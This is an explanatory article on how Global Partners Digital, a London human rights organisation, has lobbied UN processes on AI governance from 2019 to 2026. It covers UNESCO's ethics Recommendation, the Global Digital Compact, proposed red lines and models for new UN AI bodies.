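# Global Partners Digital and the United Nations' work on AI governance

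## What is Global Partners Digital, and which UN processes on AI has it tried to influence?

Global Partners Digital (GPD) is a London organisation that campaigns for human rights in the rules that governments and international bodies write for the internet and digital technology. Since 2019, part of its work has focused on the United Nations, where states and officials have written a series of texts and set up new bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). GPD, which has no vote on any of them, makes nearly the same two demands in each process: that AI governance rest on international human rights law, and that people outside government take a real part in it.

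Global Partners Digital (GPD) calls itself a "social purpose company" and believes this model gives it stability and some freedom in how it runs projects. Companies House, the UK company register, lists it as a limited company and shows that its executive director, Lea Kaspar, has been a director since January 2017. GPD is small, with eleven staff named on its website in September 2026. Three of them worked for the support unit of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online. GPD's other work covers cybersecurity, online content, internet governance and new technologies, including AI. It does research, trains campaigners and diplomats, lobbies in its own name, and has supported or partnered with more than 50 civil society organisations in over 30 countries of the Global South.

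Governments, foundations and companies fund Global Partners Digital (GPD). The funders on its website include the foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Switzerland and Finland, the US State Department, the Ford Foundation, Google and Meta. Another GPD list adds the European Commission, Mozilla and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Some of these funders have a direct interest in the outcome of UN work on AI. The ministries belong to governments that negotiate UN texts, Google and Meta build AI systems, and UNESCO wrote one of the documents that GPD tried to change. GPD says it accepts only funding compatible with its independence. Both lists mix current and past funders and give no amounts, so they don't show who paid for GPD's work on AI at the UN.

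### The terms of the debate

Global Partners Digital's *Global Digital Compact* (2023), submitted to a UN consultation that April, applied a test from international human rights law to governments' own use of AI. This law consists of the treaties and customary rules that bind states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. A state may restrict some of these rights, including privacy and freedom of expression, only if the restriction passes the test.

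A police force may run face recognition on the crowd at a demonstration only if the plan passes four tests. A law must authorise it in terms clear enough for people to know what the law allows (legality). The purpose must be one that human rights treaties accept, such as public order or the protection of other people's rights (legitimate aim). There must be no milder way to achieve that purpose (necessity), and the harm to the people scanned must not outweigh the benefit (proportionality).

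Human rights treaties bind states and leave companies largely to national law. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard from 2011, address that gap. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies must respect rights, and victims must have a remedy. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so GPD also asks states to write legal obligations. It asks companies to carry out "due diligence", which means continually checking for harm their products may do and acting on what they find. One tool for this is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system, policy or institution affects people's rights. An "ex ante" assessment is done before the system goes into use.

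The UN's Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) advises states on what these obligations mean in practice but cannot force them to comply. In May 2021, GPD contributed to OHCHR's work on AI with a submission on privacy, *Right to Privacy in the Digital Age Consultation*. GPD has since pressed for OHCHR to have a larger role in the UN's newer AI processes.

Arguments about who takes part distinguish "multilateral" processes, in which states negotiate and decide among themselves, from "multistakeholder" ones, in which civil society, companies, technical experts and academics take part alongside governments. Calling a process multistakeholder does not show how much influence the participants from outside government have. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, classes the UN's newest AI forum as multistakeholder but only "partly open", because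 civil society still faces barriers there.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is the UN's longest-running multistakeholder meeting on digital policy. It grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in two stages in 2003 and 2005, and the Secretary-General convenes it (Masango and Chan, 2026, *Global commitments, local action*). The IGF meets every year to discuss policy and adopts no binding rules. Global Partners Digital (GPD) uses it to reach people working on other processes. At the 2023 meeting in Kyoto, GPD reports that it helped run a session on bringing civil society into the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact (Global Partners Digital, 2023, *GPD at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum*).

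### The UN processes, 2019–2026

GPD has taken part in five main UN processes that bear on AI. None has produced binding law.

- 2019: The Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. The panel's members decided what went into the report and could only recommend.
- 2020–2021: An expert group at UNESCO drafted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and governments revised it in 2021. Member states adopted it that November, as the American Society of International Law, ASIL, reported.
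- 2022–2024: The UN collected views on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation covering far more than AI. States then negotiated the text and adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future; Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, expects its review in 2027.
- 2023–2024: The Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts from government, companies and civil society, according to the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The experts wrote the recommendations, and governments did not negotiate them.
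- 2025–2026: In August 2025 the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The later processes build on the earlier ones. The Advisory Body recommended both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records, and the Compact then committed states to creating them. An idea in an expert report can become an institution two years later, so campaigners have a reason to argue over non-binding documents.

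The texts can also influence policy outside the UN. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), Global Partners Digital conceded that many governments had insisted on the text's voluntary nature. It still expected the Recommendation to have weight as the first AI-specific instrument negotiated at the global level, and thought that the European Union, the Council of Europe or national governments might draw on it. The outputs of the Global Dialogue are weaker. Its co-chairs write a summary that states do not negotiate, and Global Partners Digital acknowledges that this reduces the summary's political weight.

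GPD's response to the 2019 panel, *The UN Secretary General's High-Level Panel report on Digital Cooperation*, set out positions that it would repeat for years. The panel had proposed a review across UN agencies of how human rights standards apply to the digital age. GPD objected that governments and international bodies had already been interpreting those standards for this purpose for more than two decades. Within the UN, the Human Rights Council (the intergovernmental body on rights), its independent experts and the committees that monitor the treaties were still adding to that work, and a new review might duplicate or overlook it. GPD suggested a shared, regularly updated database of the existing standards instead. On AI, it wanted the human rights framework to give practical content to ethical standards.

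GPD was equally wary of new institutions. It agreed with the panel that forums like the IGF had too little connection to the places where governments make decisions, but it wanted to strengthen that connection within existing structures. It argued that new agencies would fragment the discussion and complicate the system. By February 2025, however, GPD was advising the UN on how to set up two new AI bodies, in *GPD and ECNL share recommendations on set-up of new UN AI Initiatives* (2025), written with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). States had already committed to creating both bodies, and the open questions were about their design.

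### How an organisation without a vote works on a UN text

Global Partners Digital's *AI, Human Rights and Engaging in Policymaking* (2022), a webinar for other civil society groups, divided a policy process into five stages, which suit different tools: scoping, process formation, drafting, agreement and adoption. It advised campaigners to fit the argument to the listener, since a government unmoved by human rights may respond to an economic case or to one about the UN's development goals.

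Written consultations usually come first. On the UN's form for the Compact, *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, respondents could propose principles and then commitments for states, companies and others, using up to 2,500 characters per text box. GPD filled in the form in 2023, covering five of the Compact's proposed topics, and also published its answers as a separate document.

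Once a draft exists, proposed wording is more useful to a diplomat than general principles. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to Revision 1 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024) therefore switches to proposed wording from page 10 onwards. GPD can offer expert bodies research instead. Global Partners Digital and ECNL's *AI Global Governance* (2024) studies seventeen governance mechanisms and was meant to fill a gap that the two organisations saw in the Advisory Body's interim report.

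The UN opened nominations for the Advisory Body on 9 August 2023 and gave people until the end of that month to submit them, according to the email reproduced in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body* (Moreira, 2023). GPD headed the list of signatories to a joint letter that asked the UN to confirm that civil society would have seats and to publish the nominations afterwards (Global Partners Digital, 2023).

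In July 2024, negotiators put the third revision of the Global Digital Compact under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. States objected. Three days after the deadline, 35 organisations, including GPD, and two individuals published ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They complained that the UN had not released the revision, though they had evidently obtained a copy informally, since they quoted it paragraph by paragraph. They also objected to a change in how the text described the IGF. Earlier drafts had called it a place to discuss "public policy issues related to the Internet", but the new one mentioned only "Internet governance issues", which the signatories read as a cut to the forum's mandate.

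The episode also shows the main weakness of GPD's position, that access tends to narrow as decisions approach. The same thing happened with the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. UN organisers consulted stakeholders on 18 February 2025 and member states on 17 January and 19 February, according to the United Nations' *Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), and states then negotiated the successive drafts. GPD could still comment from outside. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published a week before the last scheduled round of informal talks, criticised the draft under discussion and urged others to lobby their governments.

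Working in coalitions helps GPD's staff of eleven keep up with these UN processes. In spring 2026, GPD made two joint submissions to the first Global Dialogue, one with five partner organisations and one with the Global Digital Rights Coalition. Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026) lists the 25 organisations that wrote the coalition's submission.

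It is hard to tell how much GPD's efforts change a text. UNESCO's online consultation in 2020 received more than 800 responses, including GPD's. When a later draft contains something GPD requested, others may have requested it too, or a government may have wanted it from the start.

### The 2023 mapping and the problem of too many forums

By autumn 2023 there were more AI processes than civil society groups could follow. On 31 October GPD published *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape*, based on a survey of international initiatives. Its researchers judged each initiative on how well it aligned with human rights and how open it was to people outside government.

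They found more than 50 active initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the UN system. Only two, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act, sought binding rules across borders. Most of the others produced voluntary guidance or reports, or held events. Actors from Europe and the United States led most of the important initiatives, and only a few took an explicitly human rights-based approach.

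The total is rough, because the article gives no rule for what counts as a single initiative, and its figure includes treaty negotiations alongside summits and industry projects. The total also dates from 2023. The web page now gives February 2026 as the date of its last update, but the numbers are the same as in the copy that Global Partners Digital marked as last updated in October 2023. In *Reflections from MAP-AI* (2026), the organisation wrote that it was revising its grid because some forums had gained influence since then, while others had merged or faded away.

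The findings on access and overlap hold whatever the exact count. The G7, for example, published its guiding principles for AI developers three working days after the last deadline for comments, and GPD doubted that anyone could have considered the comments properly in that time. Many initiatives also borrowed from one another. The G7 text drew on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by a joint EU–US council, and some observers expected it to influence the UN's Advisory Body. Campaign groups that followed only the UN would therefore miss where some of its ideas began, but they would not have enough staff to follow every initiative. GPD concluded that groups had to choose their forums, and it has since repeatedly called for UN bodies to coordinate with existing processes instead of duplicating them.

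Global Partners Digital advised favouring initiatives that seek binding rules with global reach and local effect. No UN process on AI sought binding rules, so this advice, applied strictly, would have favoured other forums. The case for staying at the UN is that governments from the Global South at least have a vote in the General Assembly, while the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe cover limited groups of states. Global Partners Digital argues that people in the Global South are among those most exposed to harm from AI and have had the least say over the rules.

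## Why does GPD want AI rules built on human rights law rather than ethics?

GPD made its fullest case for human rights law at UNESCO, whose member states decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on the "ethics" of AI. GPD published its objections on 30 April 2021, the last day of the governments' first negotiating session. It thought ethics was the wrong starting point for an international standard, though it did not object to ethics itself.

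GPD argued that human rights law already covers most of the harms that AI can cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and that the UN Guiding Principles explain what companies should do about them. States also already recognise human rights law. GPD conceded that they interpret it in different ways, but argued that a new ethical framework would be unlikely to gain the same standing. In its view, writing one implies that the existing law is unsuitable or incomplete, which gives states an opportunity to agree on standards that are weaker than the law or conflict with it. GPD also believed that some people turn to ethics to escape their legal obligations or to discredit human rights law altogether.

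GPD named nobody in support of that last claim, and the record of the talks supports it only in part. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), Iran and Russia asked to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights", but the other governments kept it. The two governments seem to have wanted rights to rank lower, but they pursued this openly and did not use ethics to disguise it.

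GPD's worry that ethics could let in weaker standards had more support. Some delegations feared that readers would think human rights law unfit for AI and replace it with ethics. They proposed amendments, but many other delegations replied that these would completely change the paragraph. The chair of the expert group that prepared the draft assured delegates that nobody meant to replace the law. Delegates still insisted that the text clearly rank human rights law as the most important source, with ethical values as guidance while the technology changes quickly.

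### The case for an ethical text

UNESCO described the draft as a framework that includes existing human rights and extends ethical reflection to issues the law does not yet address. GPD claimed that the law "largely" covers AI's harms, so the two disagreed more about how much the gaps matter than about whether they exist.

The environment is the clearest gap in human rights law, because human rights belong to people and fit poorly where the damage falls on animals or an ecosystem. In the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), UN agencies jointly praised the experts for treating environmental concerns as a basic value, and mentioned biodiversity, climate change and animal welfare. Culture is a weaker example, because a human rights treaty already covers cultural rights. Even so, the ethical framing let UNESCO's experts draw on Ubuntu,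 an African philosophy in which a person's humanity depends on recognising the humanity of others. It also let governments decide whether AI systems should have legal personality. They rejected the idea, though Japan wanted to keep the question open.

GPD saw this breadth as a drawback because the spring 2021 draft contained around 100 policy recommendations with no order of priority. The draft listed impact assessment and human oversight alongside advice on encouraging museums to use AI and on training artists in digital skills. This is a good argument for ranking the recommendations, but it does not show that human rights law could have replaced them all.

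Another argument for ethics is that human rights treaties bind states far more directly than companies, while UNESCO's text addresses every "AI actor", including researchers, businesses and end users. But the text cannot bind them, and the Guiding Principles had already given companies a responsibility of their own. Neither approach gives companies a legal duty until a state legislates.

A voluntary ethical text can also win over governments that would refuse a treaty. All 193 UNESCO members approved the Recommendation, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The United States was not a member at the time and attended the talks as an observer. Voluntary status also helped keep some of the wording strong. When Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic law, a large majority answered that this was unnecessary in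 a non-binding text. After Russia secured the words "on a voluntary basis", delegates used them as a reason not to weaken the next paragraph, on the role of business. But a text built on human rights law can be voluntary too, so this supports non-binding agreements in general rather than ethics in particular.

Ethics also has a practical weakness. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination pointed out that ethical principles often conflict and that it is unclear which should give way. For example, a larger dataset may reduce bias in an AI system but intrude on more people's privacy. The UN agencies recommended human rights law as a guide to such conflicts. According to the Board, OHCHR helped to draft these comments but UNESCO led the drafting group, so the point did not come only from defenders of human rights law.

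### How the Recommendation changed

In UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), published that May, the experts supported applying international law to AI "if this application is in line with ethical frameworks". Read literally, this made international law subordinate to ethics, which gave GPD good reason to worry. In its reply, summarised in *GPD responds to UNESCO consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), GPD asked for a new principle of "human rights respecting" and for the removal of "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life", which it considered subjective and without a clear international definition. It also wanted people to be able to challenge decisions made by AI systems, and companies to provide remedies.

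By September, the experts had dropped the condition on international law in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), but they still offered ethical values as guidance where legal norms were unclear or did not yet exist. Governments removed that phrase too. In the adopted text, UNESCO (2021) expects ethical standards to operate "in full respect of international law, in particular human rights law". GPD welcomed the result in August 2021, but it had also lowered its demand. In April it had objected to passages in which ethical values would "supplement" human rights, but by August it was content that ethics mostly appeared "as a supplement and not as a replacement".

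The paragraph on conflicts between principles changed even more. In September 2020 the experts wrote that "inevitable trade-offs" should be handled with attention to proportionality and legitimate purpose. The adopted version requires any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". States had put most of the test that human rights law applies to such limits into an ethical text, which addresses much of GPD's fear of a weaker parallel standard.

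Staying close to existing law also weakened a protection for people. The September draft gave them a "right to be aware" that an algorithm was making a decision. Some governments wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the negotiators agreed to drop the word "right" and say instead that people "should be fully informed". GPD's approach carries the same risk, since it relies on rights that states already accept. In *GPD responds to consultation on the first draft of UNESCO Recommendation* (2024), which concerned technology that reads or alters brain activity, GPD opposed creating new "neurorights" because they might dilute existing protections.

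GPD had less success with undefined terms. "Fairness" remained as a principle, though AI actors must now pursue it in compliance with international law. "Quality of life" also remained, and individuals and groups may define it for themselves as long as their definition does not lead to violations of human rights or dignity. The September draft already contained this safeguard. GPD acknowledged it but noted that other vague terms, such as "just" societies, had no similar safeguard.

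The September draft required a final human decision only in matters of life and death. GPD wanted this for any decision with serious effects on a person's rights, such as sentencing a convicted offender. In its August assessment, GPD called a new sentence, that life and death decisions should not "as a rule" pass to AI systems, too weak. But the adopted text also requires a final human decision where the effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". That would arguably cover a prison sentence. It might not cover a refused welfare payment that an appeal could restore, although the Recommendation separately lets people ask a staff member to review a decision that affects their rights.

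Governments also added a sentence that was not in the September draft: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and treating them accordingly. GPD praised the sentence as a call for prohibition, and Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* described explicit bans. Both descriptions make the sentence sound stronger than it is, because it uses "should" and the text is voluntary. It also doesn't define either practice, so a government could deny that its own cameras amount to mass surveillance.

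GPD's last concern was the ethical impact assessment, a method UNESCO was to develop for judging an AI system's effects. GPD thought it might become a useful common standard, since UNESCO's text tied it to human rights law, but feared that it would distract from assessments based purely on human rights. Under the September draft, states were to help others develop "ethical impact assessment" tools. The final version reduces the risk of distraction by adding human rights, the rule of law and democracy alongside ethics. The UN agencies had also asked for a link to human rights assessments, so the change cannot be credited to GPD alone. By February 2025, GPD was citing UNESCO's frameworks as methods that the new Scientific Panel could build on.

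UNESCO launched the ethical impact assessment in December 2022 alongside the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a tool for assessing how prepared a country is to govern AI. Much of the recent activity has involved readiness assessments. Bangladesh's report appeared in November 2025, and CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026) describes the launch of India's report at a summit in New Delhi. More than 600 people and organisations contributed to the Indian study, which looked at governance, the workforce and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Kazakhstan started an assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). These studies can show a government where its laws or skills fall short, but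 they do not determine whether a particular police force may use a particular system.

### What GPD would put in place of an ethical framework

In its April 2023 input to the Global Digital Compact, Global Partners Digital (2023) asked states to regulate AI at every stage, from design and development to use and later review. The rules would require both public bodies and companies to identify and evaluate risks to human rights. States would also update their laws on data protection and discrimination.

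Much of the programme concerns what happens when something goes wrong. People would need to know when an AI system makes a decision that may affect their rights, and to get an explanation that lets them challenge the decision. Groups as well as individuals could seek redress, and regulators would have enforcement powers. Companies would assess how their systems affect human rights, act on what they found and regularly publish the findings. GPD did not say which systems would need the fullest assessment or who would check a company's work.

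GPD relied on the test of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality for governments' own use of AI. The test would apply, for example, if a city's police wanted to connect face recognition software to a railway station's cameras to find a man wanted for murder.

A general law telling the police to prevent crime would probably fail the legality test, because people couldn't tell from it when the police may scan their faces. A law that set out who may go on the watchlist, who approves each operation and how long the police keep the images would be more likely to pass. The scanning must also have a legitimate aim, which includes catching a murderer but not recording who travels to an opposition rally. The police would then have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, such as posting officers with a photograph or searching existing footage. Scanning a station all day would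 be unnecessary if they knew which train the suspect took each morning.

Proportionality is the hardest part. Suppose 50,000 people pass through the station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in every 1,000. It would scan everyone and flag about 50 innocent people in the search for one man, who might not be there. A one-day operation might still pass if an officer checked every match and the police deleted the other scans at once. A permanent network across the city would be much harder to justify. GPD would also require a human rights impact assessment before the cameras went live, and independent oversight afterwards.

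The test puts the questions in a useful order, but two honest people could still answer them differently because "necessary" and "proportionate" are open to interpretation, much as "fairness" is. However, courts and UN human rights bodies have long experience of interpreting the legal terms, while no institution has similar authority over "quality of life". This favours GPD's approach most in countries where people can take the police to an independent court, and less at the UN, where OHCHR can only advise.

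### From a general test to a list of bans

Testing each use separately is slow, and a system may run for years before anyone challenges it. Campaigners therefore also ask for "red lines", which are bans on uses of AI that no safeguard could make compatible with human rights. In 2023 GPD wanted states to prohibit systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, but it did not name any such systems in the AI section of its input. In another section, it told states not to encourage or require face recognition, and asked for strict safeguards where they used it anyway.

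In 2024, a newly adopted UN General Assembly resolution, 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, strengthened GPD's case. According to Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), the Assembly told states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. GPD wanted the Compact to name these systems, and proposed including social scoring and any system that uses biometrics (measurements of the body or behaviour) to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions.

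This was shrewd because states had already accepted the general rule and GPD was asking only for examples. But the examples were too broad. Taken literally, a ban on using biometrics to identify people would cover airport passport gates and phones that unlock by facial recognition.

The next list, in ECNL and Global Partners Digital's *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue* (February 2025), was more careful. The two organisations limited the proposed ban on face and emotion recognition to public spaces. They kept social scoring on the list and added predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They also asked the Global Dialogue to identify other systems that states should prohibit.

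In May 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), to which GPD belongs, asked the first Dialogue to recommend red lines but didn't name the AI systems they should cover. It cited resolution 78/265 and OHCHR's earlier call for moratoria on high-risk AI. Governments can accept a moratorium more easily than a ban because a moratorium can end once adequate safeguards exist.

After the Dialogue, five civil society coalitions, including GPD's, wanted the co-chairs to name specific cases in their summary. Their list, in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), was the longest so far:

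- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to harmful treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force
- AI targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI that significantly increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

The last three entries extend the list beyond policing and public services to war and mass-casualty weapons. The list omits predictive policing and emotion recognition, which suggests that a list acceptable to five coalitions may leave out some of GPD's own priorities. The omissions do not mean that GPD has dropped either demand, because the coalitions called the list illustrative and chose cases on which they saw "clear or emerging consensus".

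The coalitions also overstated their legal support. They wrote that resolution 78/265 explicitly calls for prohibitions or moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. According to GPD's own 2024 summary, the resolution calls on states to refrain from or cease certain uses, which is weaker than a law banning those uses for everyone. UNESCO's Recommendation does name social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is voluntary for governments.

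## What kind of UN institutions for AI did GPD recommend?

A list of banned uses has little force unless some institution tracks how governments and companies use AI and presses them to comply. In late 2023 the UN began to consider what such institutions might look like. That December, the Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) published an interim report that listed seven functions for an international system of AI governance, from scientific assessment to enforcement. One organisation could perform them all, or a network could share them.

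The Advisory Body mentioned existing institutions as inspiration for several functions, but did not examine how well they worked or how they affected people's rights. On 11 April 2024 GPD and ECNL published a study that tried to examine both for seventeen of them. GPD relied on the study in its later comments on the Global Digital Compact and on the Advisory Body's final report. *AI Governance Mechanisms With A Human Rights Approach*, a Global Solutions Initiative paper by the same authors, summarised the findings for the G20 group of large economies.

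### The seventeen institutions

Global Partners Digital and ECNL sorted the institutions by their main function:

- **Research:** CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory.
- **Access to technology:** Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines.
- **Risk monitoring:** the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Financial Stability Board and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.
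- **Accountability:** the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, two UN committees that monitor human rights treaties (counted as one), the Universal Periodic Review of states' human rights records, and the World Trade Organization's dispute system.
- **Coordination:** the UN's High-level Political Forum, the bank messaging network SWIFT, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, and a digital human rights advisory mechanism that the Secretary-General had proposed in 2023.

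The researchers judged each institution on two sets of indicators. The "substantive" ones covered its effects on particular rights, such as privacy, health and freedom of association. The "procedural" ones covered who funds it, what it publishes, whether civil society can influence its decisions, and whether people it harms can appeal. The researchers then looked for the cause of each problem, so that a new AI body could avoid it.

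The study is a draft and was not presented as a full human rights impact assessment. It draws mainly on public documents, press reports and academic papers, with a few interviews. It covers only institutions that the Advisory Body or academics had already proposed as models, so it leaves out makers of technical standards such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also gives no scores. The study is useful for spotting design faults, but it can't show that one model would work better than another.

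### What the cases taught

The IPCC is the usual model for a scientific body on AI. Its experts assess the science and leave policy choices to governments, and GPD and ECNL wanted an AI body to do the same. But they objected to the IPCC's requirement that governments adopt its reports by consensus, which lets governments keep out evidence they dislike. Most of the experts also come from the Global North, and an assessment cycle lasts about five years, which is too slow for AI.

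GPD and ECNL gave no example of a finding that governments had removed. They also did not mention one benefit of consensus, that a government can't easily dismiss a report it has approved. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence credited the IPCC with building shared knowledge that steered climate negotiations towards concrete decisions.

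The UK AI Safety Institute offered another way to handle disagreement, having committed to state where experts agree and describe the debate where they don't. But it had not explicitly committed to judging risks by their effect on human rights, and GPD and ECNL feared that it would focus on safety and security at the expense of other harms. For example, a model that passes a test of whether it helps people build weapons could still discriminate against some job applicants. GPD and ECNL suggested that the UN consider combining elements of the institute and the IPCC, but conceded that the institute was too new to judge properly.

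The IAEA promotes nuclear energy and also checks that countries do not turn it into weapons. GPD and ECNL thought it a poor model for AI, because an agency with both jobs would urge countries to use AI while policing its dangers. They also criticised the IAEA's slow response to the Fukushima disaster and wrote that it could create standards but not enforce them. The last criticism fits the IAEA's advice on reactor safety better than its checks on weapons. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence pointed out that 182 states have signed safeguards agreements, which the IAEA backs with inspections and the threat of Security Council action.

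GPD and ECNL rated Gavi more highly, mainly because civil society has a permanent seat on its board. They recommended copying this, but noted that the people who receive the vaccines have no direct say. Critics also accuse Gavi of favouring new, expensive vaccines over cheaper ones. GPD and ECNL admired its ability to bargain with drug companies, because a UN body seeking affordable AI would face a similarly small group of powerful firms.

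GPD and ECNL advised against using three of the models at all. FATF sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks trying to comply have refused customers and regions they consider risky. This has heavily affected civil society groups, and FATF offers them no redress. SWIFT has no complaints mechanism and has helped transfer people's financial data without adequate safeguards. The High-level Political Forum, where states report on progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, has a vast remit but little money and no power to make decisions.

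The Advisory Body, by contrast, praised FATF. It pointed out that states and companies damage their reputations if they ignore FATF's rules, even though the rules aren't a treaty. Both assessments can be right, because FATF may change governments' behaviour and still hurt bystanders.

GPD's study called for AI accountability with penalties and redress, but none of its seventeen cases clearly combines openness to civil society with real power over governments. The institutions it praised for openness, such as the treaty committees, depend on dialogue with states that can ignore them. FATF can penalise countries but gives the people affected no say.

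### Should common norms come before access?

GPD and ECNL regrouped the Advisory Body's seven functions into four and put them in order.

| Order | Function in the study | What it took from the interim report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific assessment and risk monitoring | Assessing AI's future direction; monitoring risks |
| 2 | Coordination of legal norms and technical standards, grounded in human rights | Making rules compatible; harmonising standards and safety frameworks |
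| 3 | Access to knowledge, data and infrastructure | Helping countries develop and use AI; sharing data, computing power and talent |
| 4 | Accountability, including rapid response and remedies | Emergency response; compliance with norms |

They considered risk monitoring and coordination the most urgent because existing efforts were fragmented and the UN is good at bringing people together and exchanging information. Access and enforcement needed more agreement among states, which could develop in the Compact negotiations or in existing UN processes.

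GPD preferred the proposed advisory mechanism as a model for coordinating norms. OHCHR would run it, and it would build on the work of UN human rights experts. It was the only one of the seventeen models that did not exist, so GPD had no record to judge it by.

Another reason they put access after norms was "mission creep", their term for the way technology supplied for development can end up serving another purpose. For instance, a donor might pay for a face recognition system that checks who is entitled to food aid, and the police might later use it to identify protesters. Rules on data and risk assessment would be easier to impose before the system arrived.

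Poorer countries have good reason to object to this order. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that countries without their own capabilities could become dependent on foreign systems, including some trained on their national data. It wanted training, technical help, finance for infrastructure, a global fund for AI and mandatory sharing of technology.

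The Advisory Body's own survey supports that view. In August 2024, about 70 experts rated the importance of thirteen barriers to poorer countries using AI for economic growth and the Sustainable Development Goals. Weak infrastructure averaged 4.46 out of 5 and lack of computing power 4.44. A lack of international governance and standards came last, at 3.71. But the experts rated obstacles to using AI, so their answers do not measure how much people need protection from it.

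Holding back UN help would not stop risky technology from spreading either. A government with money can buy a surveillance system from a company without waiting for the UN to agree on standards. The delay would mainly affect governments, universities and small firms that cannot pay commercial prices.

Still, the two positions overlap. The South Centre also wanted countries to be able to test and verify AI systems, and argued that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". GPD and ECNL cited the IAEA as a good model of conditional help, because countries must follow its standards to benefit from its knowledge and training. That example supports attaching conditions to assistance, but not postponing it until every standard is ready.

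The Advisory Body leaned towards doing both at once. Its interim report set the same timetable, 12 to 24 months, for access to AI's benefits and for aligning norms. In its final report, it wanted training programmes for poorer countries to include risk assessment and safety testing. This would address much of GPD's concern about mission creep with less harm to those countries. But conditions written mostly by rich states could become another barrier, which is why the South Centre insisted that developing countries help to set the standards.

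### From the study to the Global Digital Compact

That same month, GPD applied the study to the zero draft of the Global Digital Compact. The draft proposed a Scientific Panel, a yearly Global Dialogue, a human rights advisory service and a Global Fund for AI, which would aim to start in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions. GPD accepted that the UN could usefully take on some of this work but warned against pre-empting the Advisory Body, which was still consulting.

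GPD wanted the UN to carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before creating any new body. States did not include this requirement in the adopted Compact. GPD did not say which UN office would do the assessment or how long it might take. The assessors would have needed at least a draft mandate, since the effects of a panel or fund depend on its powers and membership.

On the Scientific Panel, GPD recommended "at least annual" reporting instead of the draft's six-monthly cycle, because it thought this would better balance detailed analysis with keeping up with the technology. It also wanted the experts to state openly where they disagreed. In the final text, states committed to a panel with balanced geographical representation that would assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They dropped the six-monthly schedule and left the details to the 2025 negotiations. The Advisory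 Body dealt with the problem of speed better by proposing a yearly report, with quarterly digests and extra reports when new risks emerged.

GPD's largest request was for OHCHR's advisory service to coordinate norms, leaving the Global Dialogue to bring people together. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue would promote standards on AI safety and their compatibility with human rights law. GPD preferred OHCHR for this work because it could draw on the existing work of the UN's human rights bodies. The change would have greatly expanded the role of the service, which the draft had designed to give practical guidance to governments and companies on request.

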